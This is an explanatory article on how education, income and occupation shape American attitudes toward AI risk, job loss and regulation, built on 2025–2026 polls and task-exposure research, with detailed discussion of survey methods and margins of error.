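# Education, income and class divides in attitudes toward AI risk and regulation

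## How do polls measure class, and what do they ask about AI?

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) vary with education, income and occupation, which survey researchers usually use to measure social class. People differ in how worried they are, which harms they have in mind, whom they trust to develop AI and what they want governments to do. Most of the evidence comes from American polls from 2025 and 2026, and the rest comes from surveys in other countries and research on earlier technologies. It is still a hypothesis that college graduates worry about society and catastrophe, while people with less schooling worry about their jobs and distrust the companies that build AI. This account is common, but several recent polls contradict parts of it.

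### The national picture

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the latest result, from June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

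| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came in the eight months before August 2023, and the figure has hardly moved since. Pew worded the question differently the first time, in 2021. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), respondents then got a short definition before a question about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The change in wording probably explains little of the trend, since the reworded question got almost the same answers in 2022.

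Polls that ask about harm have shown more change lately. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, about where it stood in 2023 (40%). Quinnipiac University's national poll asked about harm and good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and was 53% in the follow-up released on September 30, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Expectations about jobs have become more pessimistic in all three series. Pew found that 71% of adults expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup found that 79% expect fewer over the next ten, up from 73% a year earlier.

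AP-NORC is a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Its October report, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), found that 64% of adults think AI in the United States is developing too quickly, a quarter think the pace is about right, and 8% think it is too slow.

### Three measures of class

Pollsters have no agreed definition of class. They can ask people which class they belong to, but AI polls mostly use household income, occupation, and whether a person has a four-year college degree. "Working class" can therefore mean adults without a degree, people on low incomes, manual and service workers, or people who choose the label themselves. These groups differ, so a figure for "the working class" is hard to interpret unless the pollster states the measure.

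Polls most often divide people by whether they have a four-year degree. People know whether they have one, the answer seldom changes after early adulthood, and government statistics give pollsters a national share to check their samples against. The education gap is the difference between how adults with and without a degree answer a question. As a measure of class, the degree misclassifies people on both sides. An electrician who never went to college but owns a thriving small firm counts as less educated, and therefore in many write-ups as working class, while a graduate who serves coffee for low pay is placed in the other group. The split also groups people who left high school early with people who have a two-year technical qualification.

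Household income classifies both of those cases correctly but misclassifies others. Quinnipiac sorts people into four bands: under $50,000 a year, $50,000 to $100,000, $100,000 to $200,000, and over $200,000. Because these bands count the whole household's income, a part-time shop assistant married to a surgeon is in the top band. A retired couple with a paid-off house and ample savings may be in the bottom one, along with a student and a single parent in debt. The same income goes much further for one person in a small town than for a family of five in an expensive city. Income is also a weak guide to economic insecurity, meaning how easily a household could fall into hardship, because that depends on savings, debts and job stability too.

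Occupation is the measure of class most directly related to the fear of losing work to a machine, but it leaves out people without a job, who were 37% of adults in Quinnipiac's March poll. The poll asked those with a job whether it was white-collar (roughly, office and professional work), blue-collar (manual work) or something else. A quarter of them chose "something else". A nurse, a waiter or a police officer may fit neither label. A prosperous electrician is blue-collar by this measure, while a badly paid call-center employee may well answer "white-collar".

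In the same poll, 66% of employed graduates called their job white-collar and 15% called it blue-collar, compared with 23% and 46% of employed people without a degree. Degree and occupation are therefore related, but only loosely. These percentages imply that more than a third of people who call their work white-collar have no four-year degree, and that about one in six of those who call it blue-collar do have one. A result for non-graduates may therefore not hold for manual workers.

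### What the questions are about

AI polls measure several distinct attitudes, and the headline figure depends heavily on which one the pollster chose. The broadest is general concern. In March, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with Pew's 52%. The results are compatible because the questions differed. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, so people could report both, and 35% said they were at least somewhat excited. Pew asked people which feeling was stronger and offered a middle answer, which 37% chose.

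Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys. Positive answers were much rarer when people were offered a middle option. They made up 9% of answers in both Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which offered one, and 34% in Quinnipiac's question about good and harm in daily life, which did not. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so it is fairly certain that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, but the size of the gap depends partly on the answer choices.

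A second distinction is between personal worry, about one's own job or life, and societal worry, about the country or humanity. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities for people, but only 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. The 70% figure includes retired people and others without work, but that does not explain the difference, because white-collar and blue-collar workers answered the question about job opportunities almost the same way as adults in general. It is therefore unclear to say that a group "worries about jobs" without specifying whether the worry is about their own jobs or jobs in general.

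Even so, personal worry is growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Gallup asked about technology in general, so its measure differs slightly from Quinnipiac's.

Harms differ in scale as well as in whom they affect. Everyday harms, such as misinformation, lost privacy, scams and poorer schooling, come from AI that is already in use or soon will be. Opinion on these harms varies by area of life. In March, 64% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in education, while on health care they split almost evenly (45% more harm, 43% more good). Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Quinnipiac's September poll found 73% very or somewhat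 concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Part of the gap between 73% and 27% must come from the wording of the questions, since a person can be concerned about something without thinking it likely.

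Polls on AI measure trust in different things. In March, 21% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought they could trust the information AI produces most or almost all of the time. In September, 24% had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup asked about businesses in general and found that 27% of respondents had a lot of or some trust in them to use AI responsibly. Other polls cover trust in public authorities, as in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. These percentages happen to be similarly low, but a person may distrust a chatbot's answers and think well of the company that makes it, or the reverse.

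Polls also measure policy preferences, meaning what people want done. Some questions only ask people to judge the present situation. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Other questions ask about priorities. Labow reported that eight in ten adults think the government should prioritize protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. Few people will object to such aims when the question mentions no trade-off. Quinnipiac's September poll did mention one, and 86% favored making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

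None of these answers measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, so people can hold any of these views and still give AI little weight when they vote. In the poll that Jain described, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI. Saad found in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections.

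### How a poll is made

A poll can represent 260 million or so adults only if its respondents resemble them. The classic method is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Quinnipiac uses random-digit dialing, in which a computer generates telephone numbers at random, so that people with unlisted numbers can be included. Live interviewers then call these numbers, which include landlines and cell phones. They retry unanswered numbers at least three times, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*. Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC instead use standing panels. They pick people at random, mostly from lists of home addresses, and invite them to join. Panel members then answer surveys chiefly online.

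An opt-in panel is a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys. It is cheaper than a random one, and pollsters try to correct for its lack of randomness afterward. For the UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion's *Survey of American Adults* (2026), YouGov interviewed 1,092 panel members online, then kept 1,000 who together resembled the population in gender, age, race and education. This matching cannot guarantee that volunteers think like other people of the same age and schooling, or that they answer carefully. Roser left opt-in polls out of the comparison for this reason, and cited one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its random panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

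Even a random sample can't be used as it is, because some kinds of people answer more readily than others, so pollsters weight the responses to match the population. If half of a poll's respondents are graduates but only 40% of adults are, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.2. Pollsters do this for several characteristics at once. AP-NORC (2026) weighted its July poll by age, gender, region, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Quinnipiac weights to census figures on gender, age, education, race and region, and in July the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) added party identification and the 2024 vote. Both pollsters weight by education but not by income. The Harvard CAPS-Harris Poll (2026), an online survey of registered voters, is an exception that also weights by income and employment. In most of the polls, then, weighting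 directly corrects the balance of graduates and non-graduates, but it corrects the balance of rich and poor only indirectly, through the other characteristics.

The margin of error expresses how far a result might stray from the truth merely because the pollster reached these people and not others. With the usual 95% level of confidence, a margin of 3 points around a result of 50% means that about 19 samples in 20 drawn in the same way would come within 3 points of the true figure. For a result near 50% the margin is

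1.96 × √(*d* × 0.25 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of respondents and *d* is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sampling raise the poll's variance above that of a simple random sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults. That makes the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people, with a margin of roughly 3.5 points. The formula covers chance alone. It leaves out bad wording, and people who never pick up the phone.

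The Quinnipiac poll of March 2026 is one of the few AI polls with published results by degree, income and type of job. Interviewers spoke to 1,397 adults nationwide between March 19 and 23. The margin of error, including the design effect, was 3.3 points for the full sample and 4.3 points for the 800 employed adults. The results by group appear as crosstabs, tables that split the answers to a question by some characteristic of the respondents. Almost every question has columns for degree and most have columns for income, but only a handful have columns for job type. Because each crosstab takes one characteristic at a time, a reader can look up non-graduates or households above $200,000, but not non-graduates in households above $200,000, such as prosperous electricians.

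Subgroup results also rest on fewer people than the overall result, so their margins of error are larger. In a March 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), the margin was 4.0 points for all 1,150 adults, 5.9 for the 534 Democrats, 6.7 for the 377 Republicans and 8.8 for the 239 people who were neither. Quinnipiac does not print subgroup margins beside its tables, but it stated with its May survey that it supplies them on request (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). If the design effect is about 1.6, as the March poll's overall margin implies, a group of 500 respondents would have a margin of about 5.5 points, and the difference between two such groups would have a margin of nearly 8.

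## Are college graduates more worried about AI, and about which harms?

### General concern

Graduates are somewhat more likely than other adults to be concerned about AI, but they are no more likely to be very concerned. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 39% of adults with a four-year degree and 38% of those without one said they were "very concerned" about AI. Another 47% of graduates and 39% of non-graduates were "somewhat concerned", bringing the totals to 86% of graduates and 77% of non-graduates, a gap of 9 points.

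In the same poll, however, non-graduates were more likely than graduates to expect AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives (58% versus 51%).

| Answer, March 2026 | Four-year degree | No four-year degree | Education gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 39% | 38% | +1 |
| Somewhat concerned about AI | 47% | 39% | +8 |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 43% | 31% | +12 |
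| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 51% | 58% | −7 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| AI will do more harm than good in health care | 39% | 47% | −8 |

With groups of this size, chance could produce a gap of up to about 7 points when percentages are near 50, so the gap on daily life is borderline. The 9-point gap in overall concern is less likely to be due to chance, because percentages around 80 vary less from sample to sample.

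The two results are compatible because a person can be concerned about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm. In the same poll, 43% of graduates were at least somewhat excited about AI and 86% were concerned, so at least 29% must have been both (86 + 43 − 100). Among non-graduates, the same calculation gives at least 8%. The poll's tables do not give the actual overlaps, but mixed feelings are probably more common among graduates. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found similarly mixed feelings among Americans overall, who were optimistic about scientific advances in AI but concerned that it may take jobs.

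Non-graduates may also see fewer benefits to weigh against the harms. In the Quinnipiac poll, 22% of them thought AI had no impact at all on their daily lives, compared with 7% of graduates. Someone who never knowingly encounters AI might give it little thought and so not be concerned, yet still see no good in it when a pollster asks.

YouGov (2026) found a similar pattern in an online poll of 1,099 adult citizens, conducted from March 31 to April 2. Among graduates, 42% expected AI to have positive effects on society and 40% expected negative ones. Among non-graduates, the figures were 25% and 48%. Graduates were also more likely to expect positive effects on their own lives (40% versus 25%), but they were about as likely as non-graduates to expect negative ones (29% versus 28%).

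YouGov also let people select as many feelings as they liked from a list. Among graduates, 45% selected "concerned", compared with 48% of non-graduates, a difference well within the range of chance. Non-graduates were more likely to be scared (26%, against 18% of graduates), and graduates were more likely to be curious (40%, against 26%). Selecting "concerned" from a list probably takes a stronger feeling than choosing "somewhat concerned" on a scale, which may be why Quinnipiac's 9-point gap does not appear here. The two polls suggest that strong concern about AI in general hardly varies with education, while milder concern is more common among graduates.

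### Everyday harms

YouGov's poll is also the most detailed source on particular harms. YouGov showed each respondent a random ten of fifteen possible effects of AI and asked how concerned they were about each. The table lists nine of the fifteen, ordered by the education gap in total concern.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned: graduates | Very concerned: non-graduates | Very or somewhat concerned: graduates | Very or somewhat concerned: non-graduates |
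|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for criminal activities | 39% | 39% | 82% | 61% |
| Misleading deepfakes | 69% | 60% | 90% | 76% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 55% | 53% | 90% | 76% |
| Political propaganda | 62% | 52% | 82% | 69% |
| Worse mental health problems | 42% | 43% | 79% | 68% |
| Less face-to-face contact | 46% | 47% | 84% | 75% |
| Reinforcement of social biases | 36% | 38% | 70% | 63% |
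| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 57% | 84% | 78% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 48% | 51% | 81% | 77% |

Total concern was higher among graduates in every row, but the "very concerned" shares were nearly the same in most rows. Averaged over all fifteen harms, graduates led by 10 points on total concern and by only 1 point on strong concern. The 10-point lead almost exactly matches the difference in "not sure" answers, which averaged 16% among non-graduates and 6% among graduates. Non-graduates were thus less likely to give an opinion, but no more likely to dismiss these harms.

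About 470 non-graduates and 260 graduates answered about each harm, so a gap in the share who were very concerned has to be close to 10 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Graduates were ahead by about that much only on deepfakes and political propaganda. The largest gap in the other direction was on the replacement of human jobs, where 48% of non-graduates and 40% of graduates were very concerned.

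Among both graduates and non-graduates, more people were very concerned about deepfakes (realistic but fabricated video or audio) than about any other harm. Graduates' greater concern about deepfakes does not seem to come from having been fooled more often. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 27% of graduates and 28% of non-graduates had shared a video that they later found out was AI-generated. Similar shares of graduates (58%) and non-graduates (56%) were confident that they could tell a real recording from a fake, although more non-graduates were "very" confident (20%, compared with 14% of graduates).

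Misinformation can also mean false answers from AI itself, which non-graduates suspect more than graduates do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 32% of non-graduates and 19% of graduates thought they could hardly ever trust information generated by AI. YouGov found that 57% of graduates trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, compared with 42% of non-graduates. Which group is more worried about misinformation therefore depends on whether the question is about people using AI to deceive or about AI's own mistakes.

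The evidence that graduates worry more than non-graduates is strongest for elections. The share strongly concerned about political propaganda was 10 points higher among graduates. In the Quinnipiac poll, 92% of graduates and 79% of non-graduates wanted the federal government either to ban AI-generated images and audio in political ads or to require their disclosure.

Elon University found a similar pattern in an earlier survey about the effects of AI by 2040, which compared graduates with people who had a high-school education or less. Graduates were more likely to expect mostly negative effects on politics and elections, privacy, colleges, wealth inequality and civility. The gaps across the subjects in Elon's chart ranged from 6 to 19 points. But 46% of graduates expected mostly positive effects on people's day-to-day work, compared with 21% of the less educated group. Elon's comparison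 leaves out people who went to college but did not finish a degree, which probably makes its gaps larger than they would be in a comparison with all non-graduates.

In YouGov's poll, graduates and non-graduates were almost equally likely to be very concerned about privacy (55% and 53%). This worry is so widespread that it leaves little room for a large gap. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew report based on 5,119 adults, found that about seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure and only 3% expected it to make it more secure. The report's demographic tables divide people by family income, not education. Some of the worry probably predates AI. When YouGov asked earlier in 2026 about technology in general, 83% of adults were concerned about its effects on personal privacy.

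The use of AI for crime, which would include scams, had the largest gap in total concern between graduates and non-graduates, at 21 points. This is weak evidence that graduates fear crime more, because 39% of each group was very concerned, and 24% of non-graduates were not sure, compared with 8% of graduates.

Graduates are generally more optimistic about AI than non-graduates, but not about its effect on education. In the Quinnipiac poll, they were more hopeful about daily life and especially about health care, where 50% of graduates and 39% of non-graduates expected AI to do more good than harm. In education, 64% of each group expected more harm than good. Quinnipiac University's *Americans Want College Students Taught AI but Wary of AI Use* (2026) found that Americans think it important for college students to learn how to use AI, but doubt its effect on students' ability to learn. People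 may accept AI as a subject of study but dislike students using it to do their work.

Strong concern about creativity and relationships varies little with education. About half of each education group was very concerned that AI would diminish human creativity and drive, and slightly fewer were very concerned about a decline in face-to-face contact. These worries are mostly about other people. When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults how chatbots affected them, only 11% said chatbots hurt their creativity, while about one in five said chatbots helped it. Few reported any effect on their personal relationships.

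### Catastrophic risk

Graduates might be expected to worry more about catastrophe too, because the idea that AI could wipe out humanity comes largely from researchers and technology companies. Most Americans are now at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 38% of adults were very concerned about this, 35% somewhat concerned and 25% not concerned. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised these figures.

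When the same poll asked which of two dangers concerned people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Many of those who were concerned about survival may therefore have had terrorists or hostile governments in mind, so the answers about survival do not show that 73% of Americans fear an AI that escapes human control.

In its spring poll, YouGov asked a starker question, about how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and offered "not sure" as an answer. 45% of adults were very or somewhat concerned. The answers by education were as follows.

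| Concern that AI will end the human race | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 14% | 20% |
| Somewhat concerned | 29% | 26% |
| Not very concerned | 27% | 19% |
| Not at all concerned | 21% | 13% |
| Not sure | 10% | 22% |

These figures contradict the claim that educated people worry more about catastrophe. About the same share of graduates (43%) and non-graduates (46%) were concerned, and non-graduates were 6 points more likely to be very concerned. The clearest difference is that 48% of graduates were unconcerned, compared with 32% of non-graduates. This 16-point gap is about twice what chance would easily explain, while the 6-point gap in strong concern is barely large enough to detect. The result comes from one question put to an opt-in panel, so it cannot establish that graduates worry less, but it does make it unlikely that they worry much more.

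The same people answered questions about everyday harms and about extinction. Graduates were less often unsure than non-graduates about both. They were more often concerned about every harm in the earlier table, but more often unconcerned about extinction. Among people who gave an opinion on extinction, 59% of non-graduates and 47% of graduates were concerned.

Graduates were as likely as non-graduates to be very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions (57% of each group), and about as likely to be very concerned that AI would help create harmful weapons (43% of graduates and 45% of non-graduates). Graduates were less concerned about the end of the human race than about either of these harms.

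Graduates do not seem to doubt that AI will become very powerful. In YouGov's poll, 57% of graduates thought that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so, compared with 52% of non-graduates. The difference was similarly small in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. In that survey, 70% of college-educated adults and 65% of others expected companies to develop "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best human performance at almost every mental task. The answers don't show whether graduates think such systems would be unlikely to kill everyone, or think it possible but don't dwell on it.

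People who have worked in the technology industry answer somewhat as graduates do. In its survey on technology in general, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that any technology would end the human race. Among those who had ever worked in the industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not, compared with 41% and 45% of all adults. People familiar with the industry are apparently less likely to be undecided, but not much more afraid. The 41% is close to the 45% who were concerned about AI in particular, so some of the concern about AI may be general unease about technology.

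The best evidence for the opposite view comes from Bryson Gillette's survey, although it compares people by their knowledge of AI, not their education. After describing superhuman AI, the survey asked whether each of six risks was a good or bad reason not to develop it. Overall, 66% thought the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason, including 79% of people who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do and 48% of those who scored lowest. The high scorers were more educated than the low scorers, 78% of whom had not completed college. But nearly half of the high scorers were not college-educated either, so the gap between the two groups is weak evidence of how large an education gap would be, or whether there is one.

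The question was also easy to agree with, because a person can think that extinction would be an excellent reason not to build something and still consider it very unlikely. People gave all six risks almost the same rating, between 61% and 66%, even though the list ranged from human extinction to the transformation of society and values, so many respondents were probably expressing a general wariness of superhuman AI. That wariness does not seem to depend on education. The 64% of adults who thought that companies should never develop superhuman AI, or should do so only after confirming that it is safe and controllable, had about the same mix of education as adults overall.

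Being concerned about extinction is different from thinking it likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred may be very concerned because the loss would be so great, while someone who puts it much higher may think worrying is pointless. In the poll that Jain reported, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, well below the share who were concerned in either Quinnipiac's or YouGov's poll. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they do not see its effects in their own lives.

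The education gap reverses between some of these measures. Graduates are slightly more likely to expect AI to surpass people but slightly less likely to be concerned that it will end the human race. Neither gap may carry over to the probability people give to extinction, or to how much AI matters to them when they vote. For instance, non-graduates could be more frightened by the idea of extinction and still give it a lower probability if they rarely think about AI.

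Most people also don't think of catastrophe first when they hear about AI. Gottfried and colleagues asked adults to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that came to mind. The most common answer was chatbots, at 29%. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as "The Terminator", and 4% gave a negative view of AI. This question does not measure how likely people think a disaster is, but the answers suggest that much of the concern in the other polls appears only after pollsters raise the subject.

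## Which workers expect AI to take their jobs?

AI can now do more of the work in offices than in warehouses or on building sites, so graduates hold most of the jobs it could most easily change. Yet graduates are no more likely than other workers to worry about losing their jobs, and are slightly less likely to worry a great deal.

### How researchers score exposure

Occupational exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them yet. Researchers estimate it from lists of tasks, and the usual American list is O*NET, a government-sponsored database of about 19,000 tasks across nearly 900 occupations.

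Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used a language model to split each of these tasks into three to six steps. For a tax preparer, the task of preparing returns includes reviewing the client's documents, computing taxable income and authorizing the return. Models from three AI companies then rated each step in three ways: how much time AI could save, whether AI could complete the step to a professional standard without a person, and whether a person keeps an advantage because the step requires physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment. Averaging over the steps, with more weight on those that take longer, gives three percentages for each task. The task's exposure score is

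(*A* + *B* + (100 − *C*)) / 3,

where *A* is the share of time AI could save, *B* is the share of the task it could complete alone, and *C* is the share on which people keep an advantage. A task with *A* = 60, *B* = 30 and *C* = 40 scores 50.

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) built a British index from what workers say about their own jobs. In a national survey, workers rated the importance of up to 44 activities, from reading long documents to using physical strength. For each of 25 groups of occupations, nine language models then estimated how likely it was that generative AI could cut the time each activity takes by at least a quarter. Time a chatbot could save by itself counts in full, and time it could save only with other software or image recognition counts half. A worker's score is the average across all activities, weighted by their importance in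 that worker's job.

Henseke and colleagues then ranked 5,784 workers by score, from 0 for the least exposed to 100 for the most exposed.

| Occupational group in Britain | Average exposure percentile | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Higher managers, professionals, technicians | 69.0 | 66.5–71.7 |
| Lower managers, associate professionals, clerical workers | 65.3 | 62.2–68.2 |
| Skilled trades, personal services, sales | 28.7 | 27.0–30.6 |
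| Operatives, elementary occupations, customer service | 13.9 | 12.0–15.3 |

Elementary occupations are jobs such as warehouse and construction labor. The gap between the upper two groups and the lower two comes mostly from a few activities. Reading and writing long documents, keeping up to date, and applying new knowledge got the highest exposure ratings, while every model rated physical strength and stamina lowest.

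The models' rankings of jobs matched much more closely than their exposure scores did. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. It is therefore fairly safe to say that an accountant's job is more exposed than a warehouse worker's, but not to say what share of all jobs is "highly exposed".

This order reverses that of earlier automation. Industrial robots and older software worked best on routine, rule-based tasks, such as repetitive assembly or processing standard forms, and mostly affected manual and clerical workers. The British index correlates at −0.58 with a well-known older measure of automation risk and at −0.47 with a measure of exposure to robots, so jobs that rank high on the index tend to rank low on the other two. Clerical work is an exception because it was vulnerable to earlier software and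 is also highly exposed to generative AI.

Exposure also rises with education. British graduates ranked 25 points higher than workers whose highest qualification was at secondary level, and people with less than that ranked another 12 points lower. Nearly all of this difference comes from the jobs people hold. Among workers in the same detailed occupation, graduates ranked only about 3 points higher.

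### Jobs in general and one's own job

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the share who do hardly varies by class. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of graduates and 68% of non-graduates expected fewer job opportunities, as did 71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Among all adults, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

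Far fewer workers were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, and here their occupation made a difference.

| Concern about own job, March 2026 | Graduates | Non-graduates | White-collar | Blue-collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 7% | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Somewhat concerned | 23% | 18% | 23% | 13% |
| Not so concerned | 29% | 17% | 27% | 16% |
| Not concerned at all | 41% | 53% | 41% | 60% |

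White-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to be at least somewhat concerned (32% versus 22%), which fits the exposure scores. The clearest difference is in the share who were not concerned at all, which was 60% of blue-collar workers and 41% of white-collar workers. With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of about 10 points in that share, but is unlikely to produce one of 19.

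Total concern was the same among graduates and non-graduates, at 30%. More non-graduates were very concerned, although that 5-point difference is only just large enough to detect, and more were not concerned at all.

Non-graduates can be as concerned as graduates overall, even though blue-collar workers are less concerned than white-collar workers, because many non-graduates belong to neither group. About three in ten employed non-graduates chose neither label for their job, compared with two in ten graduates. The poll's tables have no column for these workers, but the other columns imply that about 37% of them were concerned, more than in either labeled group. Many of them probably work in shops, restaurants or care homes. The 37% figure is a rough estimate based on about 200 people.

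Some of the unconcerned non-graduates may also be young people in temporary jobs. In the same poll, 81% of Generation Z adults (born from 1997 to 2008) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, the highest share of any generation, but only 26% of those with a job were concerned about that job. A student who works in a café may expect AI to damage the career she is training for and still see no threat to the café job. In Pew's polling, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to take away jobs over the next two decades rose from 61% in 2024 to 73%, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026).

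*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) found a similar difference between occupations in a larger survey. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought it was certain, very likely or somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Jacobs noted that this pattern matches research on which tasks AI could automate. The polling organization More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in June and July 2026, about 2,000 each in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, using quotas for age, gender, education and region. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

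These percentages pool four countries, and the Indian sample was unusual. Because the survey was online, it reached mainly educated, urban Indians, 84% of whom had white-collar jobs, compared with 65% to 71% of respondents elsewhere. Indians therefore make up roughly 29% of the white-collar group but roughly 15% of the manual and service group. Since they were also especially worried about automation, this could exaggerate the gap between the groups, but it can't explain most of it. If Indian workers were 30 points more likely than others to expect replacement, and occupation made no difference within any country, the pooled gap would be about 4 points. The actual gap is nearly 12.

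Workers can also expect to be replaced without fearing it. Jacobs grouped workers by whether they most valued pay and benefits, purpose, community or status in their work. Among workers who expected AI to replace their job, only 23% of those who most valued pay thought AI would improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with 44% to 54% in the other three groups. Many people who expect to be replaced thus seem to expect other work in their field, so the 40% and 29% don't measure how many workers fear replacement.

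### Two polls from June 2026

Two American polls from the same week seem to disagree about education. A summary in Ground News' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, which collects coverage of a Reuters/Ipsos poll, listed university graduates among the people most worried about unemployment. The news service The Center Square reported that people with less education were more concerned in its own poll.

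The claim about graduates does not match what Reuters reported. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) found that 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and that this worry was "spread fairly evenly" by age, gender and education. The story also noted that Democrats were more worried than Republicans and that the Democratic Party attracts more graduates. Someone could have misread this as a finding about graduates, but there is no evidence that this happened.

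The polls also asked different people about different things.

| | Reuters/Ipsos | The Center Square |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 3–8 | June 1–4 |
| Sample | 4,531 adults | 2,585 registered voters |
| Whose job | Respondent's or a household member's | Respondent's, and apparently others' in the community |
| Overall result | 53% worried, 37% not worried | 36% very and 34% somewhat concerned |
| Result by education | About even | "Very concerned": 40% of those with a high-school education or less |

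Ipsos (2026) drew its respondents from KnowledgePanel, its randomly recruited panel, and reported a margin of error of 1.5 points for the full sample. It asked about the household, so respondents could be worried about someone else's job as well as their own. A retired teacher may worry about a son who lives at home, and a nurse with a secure job may worry about her husband's job in customer service. Members of a household often have different levels of education, so a question about households will tend to hide differences between individuals.

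The Center Square seems to have asked an even broader question. In its poll, 72% of people aged 65 and over were concerned about AI replacing "their jobs or those of others in the community". Most people of that age have retired, so they are unlikely to have been thinking only of their own jobs. The broader wording probably explains much of the gap between the 70% who were concerned in this poll and the 30% of workers in Quinnipiac's who were concerned about their own jobs.

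The education gap in The Center Square's poll is also modest. The Center Square reported that 38% of voters without a college degree were very concerned, compared with 36% of all voters, but gave no figure for graduates. If graduates are about 40% of registered voters, a little under a third of them would have been very concerned, a gap of between 5 and 8 points.

The two polls therefore do not conflict, because Reuters described how many people were worried at all and The Center Square compared how many were very concerned. Quinnipiac's poll measured both. It found no education gap in total concern about one's own job, but non-graduates were slightly more likely to be very concerned. In YouGov's spring poll, more non-graduates than graduates were also very concerned about AI replacing human jobs. Some people with less schooling do worry intensely about their jobs, as is commonly claimed,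 but graduates worry too.

### Why worry does not follow exposure

A worker in an exposed occupation will not necessarily lose work. If AI can do part of a job, the worker may spend more time on the rest, and the employer may hire more people because each one produces more. Exposure scores measure only what AI can do, so they leave out these responses.

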